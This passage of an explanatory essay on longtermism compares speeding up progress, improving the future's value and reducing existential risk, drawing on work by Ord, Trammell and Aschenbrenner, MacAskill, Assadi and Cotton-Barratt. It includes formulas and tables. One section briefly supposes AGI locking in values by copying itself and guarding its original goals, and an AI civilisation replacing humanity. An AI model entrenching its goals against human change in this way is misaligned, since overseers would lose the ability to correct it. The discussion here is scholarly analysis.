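The second row describes what Nick Bostrom calls transition risk, which comes from taking a step, such as trying out a dangerous new technology. Taking the step sooner doesn't avoid the danger. The third row describes state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as one where rival countries keep large nuclear arsenals. Leaving that situation a year sooner avoids a year of risk.

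One forum reader worked out a general version in which progress is partly random and the risk of extinction depends only on how advanced humanity is. If A is the expected value of the stretch that humanity skips, and P is the chance that humanity would have survived it, then skipping it changes the value of the future from V to (V – A)/P. The reader concluded that skipping is bad if P is close to 1, but when V is enormous, P has to be extremely close to 1. In the worked example, skipping a year is worthwhile if that year's risk is greater than about one in 100 million.

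If total existential risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology, an advancement reduces that risk and can be worth a share of the whole future. This is how risk works in the simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. For example, a stage with a risk of 0.1% a year carries a total risk of about 9.5% if it lasts a century, and about 4.9% if humanity gets through it in half the time. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any pace, so faster progress cannot make it more likely. For the same reason, catastrophe is eventually certain if humanity stops permanently at any level.

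Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption to make technology safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government spends a growing share on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve of the same shape in economics. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer.

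In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, existential risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year advancement multiplies that chance by about 1.011, which adds roughly 0.7 percentage points. By Ord's formula for existential risk, this is worth 1.1% of the future. In a million-year future with a fixed survival curve, the same ten years would be worth only about 0.001%. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's settings partly to make the rise and fall in risk easy to see, so the 0.7-point gain is an illustration of the model rather than a forecast.

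The result weakens if risk comes from developing new technologies. If the danger of each development doesn't depend on how quickly the next one follows, speeding them all up leaves total risk unchanged. If developing many at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress raises total risk unless the government responds well enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best possible safety policy makes faster progress more likely to reduce risk, but they acknowledge that real policy may fall far short of that.

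They also give an example in which uneven progress is disastrous. Dangerous technology advances as a power of time, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If the exponent is 0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If faster progress raises the exponent to 1.5, that chance falls to zero.

In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes more cautiously from economic models of this kind that we should take seriously the claim that safety deserves more attention than faster growth.

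Ord regards the 2024 model as a promising way to cover both kinds of risk and the cases in between. He is less hopeful that progress will lengthen our future by protecting us from natural threats. The fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so there is little to remove. Meanwhile, progress seems to be creating larger risks.

### Advancing some kinds of progress and not others

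Several forum readers doubted that anyone could advance every kind of progress at once. In practice people fund a vaccine or reform an institution, which advances some fields more than others. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for deliberately favouring some fields, a broader version of Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. He thinks efforts to advance progress would need uneven effects like these to be worth more in the long term than reducing existential risk. He suggests advancing defensive technologies and collective wisdom, which could reduce existential risk, and moral progress, which could improve the values that eventually become permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

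Ord points out an uncomfortable consequence of this idea. If advancing everything together would be bad, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything. Scientific, technological and economic progress made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, so the argument could favour delaying these kinds of progress while advancing morality and institutions.

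One forum reader reported the objection that steering progress is even harder than planning an economy. Its supporters accept steering only in a few cases, such as banning certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Another argued that the parts of progress are hard to separate because economic growth, peace, democracy and egalitarian values reinforce one another. If so, holding back the economy might also hold back the moral and institutional progress that Ord wants to advance.

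## Can raising the value of the future matter as much as reducing existential risk?

An enhancement that multiplies the value of every future year by γv is worth (γv – 1)v̄τ, and a reduction in existential risk that multiplies the chance of survival by γp is worth (γp – 1)v̄τ. Both are proportional to the size of the future, v̄τ, so the action with the larger factor is worth more. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth as much as making every future year 1.25% better, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a trillion.

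A gain of δv units a year is worth more than reducing existential risk when

δv/v̄ > γp – 1

How a gain compares with reducing existential risk again doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, but it does depend on how valuable the average year is. In the worked example, the average future year is worth about 99.5 units, so a gain would have to add more than 1.24 units a year to beat a rise in the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. That is more than humanity's entire value today, which is 1 unit a year. If humanity instead stayed at today's level for a million years, a gain of 0.0125 units a year would match that rise. Gains therefore compare best with reducing risk when the future is not much better than the present.

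### When later generations don't want the improvement

Ord doubted many proposed enhancements because later generations could make the same improvements themselves. MacAskill replied in 2023 that Ord's chapter gave enhancements too little attention, and that future people might not want to make those improvements. He imagined one society run by hedonists, who try to produce as much happiness as possible, and another run by people who try to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Even if the hedonists produce more value, the other society won't necessarily switch to hedonism later, because its people don't want to. MacAskill thinks Ord's doubt holds only if future people will work out what is morally right and then act on it.

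Ord answered that he might count permanent control by the wrong group as an existential catastrophe, since it would lock in a mistaken moral system. For an example that isn't existential, he suggested looking for something smaller or only partly permanent. Of the options in his chapter, he said he was most excited about reducing existential risk, followed by enhancements.

Ord estimates that at most about a tenth of V could remain after an existential catastrophe, so a future could be much worse than the best one without counting as such a catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives and is equally likely to settle permanently on values that produce 100 units or 60. The expected value is 80 units. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worse values to the better ones adds 0.4 units, or 0.5%. That is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.4%.

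MacAskill also wanted to separate two aims that the term "existential risk" combines, raising v̄ and raising τ. He thinks τ is close to all-or-nothing, because humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or so, or last for billions. But v̄ could be anywhere between the best and the worst possible, so he sees no reason to consider only drastic changes to it. One case where he thinks v̄ matters more is when the future would have zero or negative value. A forum reader explained that raising τ is good only if the future is good, whereas raising v̄ is always good. MacAskill thinks τ matters more if nearly all surviving civilisations would end up with good values, or would easily reach some upper limit on value.

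### How far will the future fall short of its best?

MacAskill developed the distinction with the economist Philip Trammell in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). (Forethought is the research organisation where MacAskill works.) Their model multiplies two quantities:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

- S, or Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to guarantee a future of almost no value.
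- F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

They define the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the futures a person thinks might happen, weighted by probability. A future has "almost no value" if its value differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. They also assume that nothing we do now changes humanity's chance of surviving after 2100.

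Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that expected value, while raising F by one point adds 0.8, eight times as much. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare cutting each factor's shortfall from 100% by the same proportion. Existential risk is 20%, so cutting it by 1% raises S by 0.2 points. F falls short by 90 points, so cutting that shortfall by 1% raises F by 0.9 points, which adds 36 times as much expected value. The table also includes their range of estimates.

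| S | F | One point of F compared with one point of S | 1% cut in F's shortfall compared with 1% cut in existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

They lean towards the higher figures and put the overall ratio at about 100.

In Ord's terms, raising F from 10% to 11% is an enhancement with γv = 1.1, which makes the whole future 10% better. Raising S from 80% to 81% gives γp = 1.0125, which makes survival 1.25% more likely. The one-point increase in F is therefore worth eight times as much, but it could easily be more than eight times as hard to achieve. F also has more room for improvement. Raising it to 100% would multiply expected value by 10, while removing all existential risk would multiply it by 1.25.

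The ratios depend on how good the best feasible future is. If it turned out to be twice as good as previously thought, and nothing else changed, F would fall from 10% to 5%. One point of F would then be worth 16 times one point of S, even though no available action would do more good than before. Ord's factors avoid this problem because they compare the future with what we would otherwise expect, rather than with the best feasible future.

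MacAskill and Trammell also argue that raising S may be worth less than it seems, because existential risk is likely to be highest in worlds that are going badly in other ways. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and existential risk at 2%, or badly run, with F at 1% and existential risk at 38%. F still averages 10% and existential risk 20%. But if an action prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of F is then only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much as the averages suggest. Ord's formula leaves this out because it treats V as unrelated to risk.

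The correlation could also go the other way, making it more valuable to save the world when the risk is high. If computers can in principle run AI far more efficiently than they do now, dangerous AI may arrive sooner, and a surviving civilisation could create more value with the same computing power. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument weaker, but admit that the matter is debatable.

### Neglected, and perhaps for a reason

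The value of an extra person or dollar also depends on how many others are working on the problem. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. They expect spending on survival to grow as the dangers become clearer, because most people don't want to die. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that would kill them all 0.1 percentage points less likely. Hardly anyone has a comparable interest in, say, how people will use resources outside the solar system.

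Participants in an online symposium questioned the trillion-dollar figure. Government departments use the value of a statistical life to choose between ordinary safety measures, and it may be a poor guide to what the public would pay to avoid extinction. But the general claim doesn't depend on the exact amount, since survival clearly has more natural supporters.

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring. The lack of public interest that makes Flourishing neglected may also make it hard to improve. Some people may resist, for example if giving AI systems rights would leave them worse off. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for AI rights or for space usually need legislation, and often international agreement. Some of the problems will arise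 only after AI has become very advanced, so early work may prove irrelevant. Other work may take too long to produce results, and MacAskill and Trammell think their case is stronger if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, is at least three years away.

Their main reply is that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If progress depends on the logarithm of the resources spent, a problem ten times less tractable than normal would need about 1,000 times the resources to get a tenth of the way to a solution. A problem ten times more tractable than normal would be nearly solved once resources doubled. They expect most problems that are tractable at all to fall within this hundredfold range.

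Multiplying their figures for scale and neglectedness would favour Flourishing over reducing existential risk by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Even a hundredfold disadvantage in tractability would not cancel that, yet they conclude only that the two deserve comparable priority. That caution is sensible, because the figures are guesses and aren't independent. If a problem is neglected because almost nobody can be persuaded to care about it, counting its neglectedness as a full advantage overstates the case for working on it.

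### A safer world that is worth less

Risk reduction and enhancement can also conflict, as MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), which they summarise in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. They argue against Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is that people trying to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

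They divide the value of an action into two parts. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for the baseline, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The action's value is then

(Px – Pb)Kb + Px(Kx – Kb)

The term (Px – Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx – Kb) is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if there is no catastrophe. In Ord's notation, the two terms add up to (γpγv – 1)pV, so an action that affects both survival and value multiplies the expected value of the future by γpγv.

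MacAskill and Assadi apply this to a future in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every point in time.

Here γp is 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, and γv is 0.95. Their product is about 0.96, so forming the government reduces the expected value of the future by about 4%. Its existential impact is +1% of V and its trajectory impact is –5% of V. Under maxipok, forming the government is still the right choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts. With a 5% loss in value, the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

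### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Maxipok would still be good advice if cases like this almost never arose. They would almost never arise if nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, γv is always close to 1 once humanity has avoided catastrophe, and only γp can change much.

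One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested something like this. It might happen because people's selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so once they are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good would decide how they use almost all their remaining resources. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as a desire to live as long as possible, and that moral wishes can be mistaken. For example, people might use most of the universe's resources to build temples to their favourite god. An immortal dictator might understand what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

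A forum reader defended a weaker kind of convergence, arguing that if future people want to do whatever is actually right, rather than promote a particular cause, they have a reason to pool their evidence, and their moral views should grow closer. This would make outcomes more alike even if the shared view was wrong. But the argument doesn't apply to people who lack that wish, like MacAskill and Assadi's dictator.

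Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit that is easy to reach. Few people would give up a future in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, with little human or animal suffering, for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, and roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. If value peaks at about one happy solar system but badness keeps growing with size, even a tiny chance of the worst future could make survival bad in expectation, in which case a theory meant to support Maxipok would imply that extinction is better.

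Finally, the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any others, which would make a future that didn't pursue them nearly worthless by comparison. People's reports of their own experiences give mixed evidence. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But experiments on light, sound and weight find that sensation grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, since human experience may reveal little about what other minds could feel.

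They argue that Dichotomy would probably fail even if the best uses were that much better, because different groups might divide up the resources. If groups that pursue the best uses control 20% of the resources, the future has about 20% of its possible value. Increasing their share to 21% would be a 5% enhancement, worth four times as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. The forum reader objected that this works only if there are few groups, because with a vast number their differences would average out, the total value would be hard to influence, and the priority would be to survive until the resources are divided.

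MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is correct, and averaging a two-peaked distribution with a more even one gives substantial probability to futures between the peaks. This argument fails if the stakes are much higher on the theories that support Dichotomy, because those theories would then dominate the average. But weighting theories by their stakes would give even more weight to more extreme theories, however unlikely, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

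### What could make the effects last?

Even if in-between futures are possible, an enhancement competes with existential risk reduction only if its effects last. MacAskill and Assadi rely on lock-in to make them last. They think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen.

AGI could enforce a constitution or a set of laws indefinitely. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and compare its current goals with its original ones. Space settlement could also make an early division of resources permanent. Because stars are so far apart, a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, and so keep its territory and values.

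Earlier events could determine who is in control when this happens. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to extend it by another twenty, and develop AGI within that period. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest both delaying permanent decisions and improving them. For example, treaties on space resources could expire unless countries renew them, and countries could prevent any one company or government from controlling AGI.

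Lock-in is a forecast that some people doubt. In the online symposium, one participant guessed that extinction this century was at least as likely as lock-in. A forum reader argued that an AGI would keep learning, and that new evidence could change its concepts and so, in effect, its values. Slightly random behaviour could also let a society escape eventually. Neither point rules out lock-in, but over billions of years even a small yearly chance of escape adds up. A better constitution that lasted only a million years of a billion-year future would have a thousandth of the value of a permanent enhancement of the same size, assuming every year was worth about the same.

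As MacAskill and Assadi point out, someone who thinks lasting effects of this kind are impossible should care about the survival of civilisation in general, rather than simply return to Maxipok. Civilisation would still survive if an AI civilisation replaced humanity, so this view gives little reason to work on AI alignment, which many longtermists consider the most important way to reduce existential risk.

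### Survival as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives. An example where it fails, like the world government, isn't enough to reject it. Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and he thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest some options without showing that pursuing them would do more good.

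Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that have predictable effects and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been without them. If so, those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, as Ord had said of MacAskill's example. If the world government reduced the value of the future by 95% instead of 5%, following Maxipok would correctly lead us to reject it. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. His 10% figure rests on intuition, and MacAskill and Assadi stipulate their 5%. The disagreement depends mostly on how much value a typical lock-in would destroy, and nobody has good evidence about that.

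Another forum reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision procedure, to make permanent. A symposium participant described attempts to change the long-term trajectory as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. *Beyond Maxipok* proposes the more modest aim of helping the world reach a position where it can reflect well on what to do, without yet choosing the process. Countries would still have to agree on a process eventually.

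Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give a more general reason for caution in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think the standard argument for longtermism supports only a minimal version, on which society should spend significantly more on reducing existential risks from technology. That might take less than 2% of world output. On the expansive version, there are many very different ways to improve the far future, and long-term effects matter most in nearly every decision. They say the expansive version may be true, but the arguments for it are more speculative. Extinction is clearly permanent, whereas most other ways to improve the far future depend on long chains of cause and effect that are hard to predict.

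They add that if reducing these risks were the only effective way to help the far future, it would be more informative to talk about existential risk than about longtermism. But they also note that some broad improvements would reduce risk indirectly. Better education could lead voters to demand better policies on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and people with better values would presumably try harder to prevent catastrophe. Work on values could therefore raise γp as well as γv, and the increase in γp would still count even if later generations would have adopted the same values anyway.
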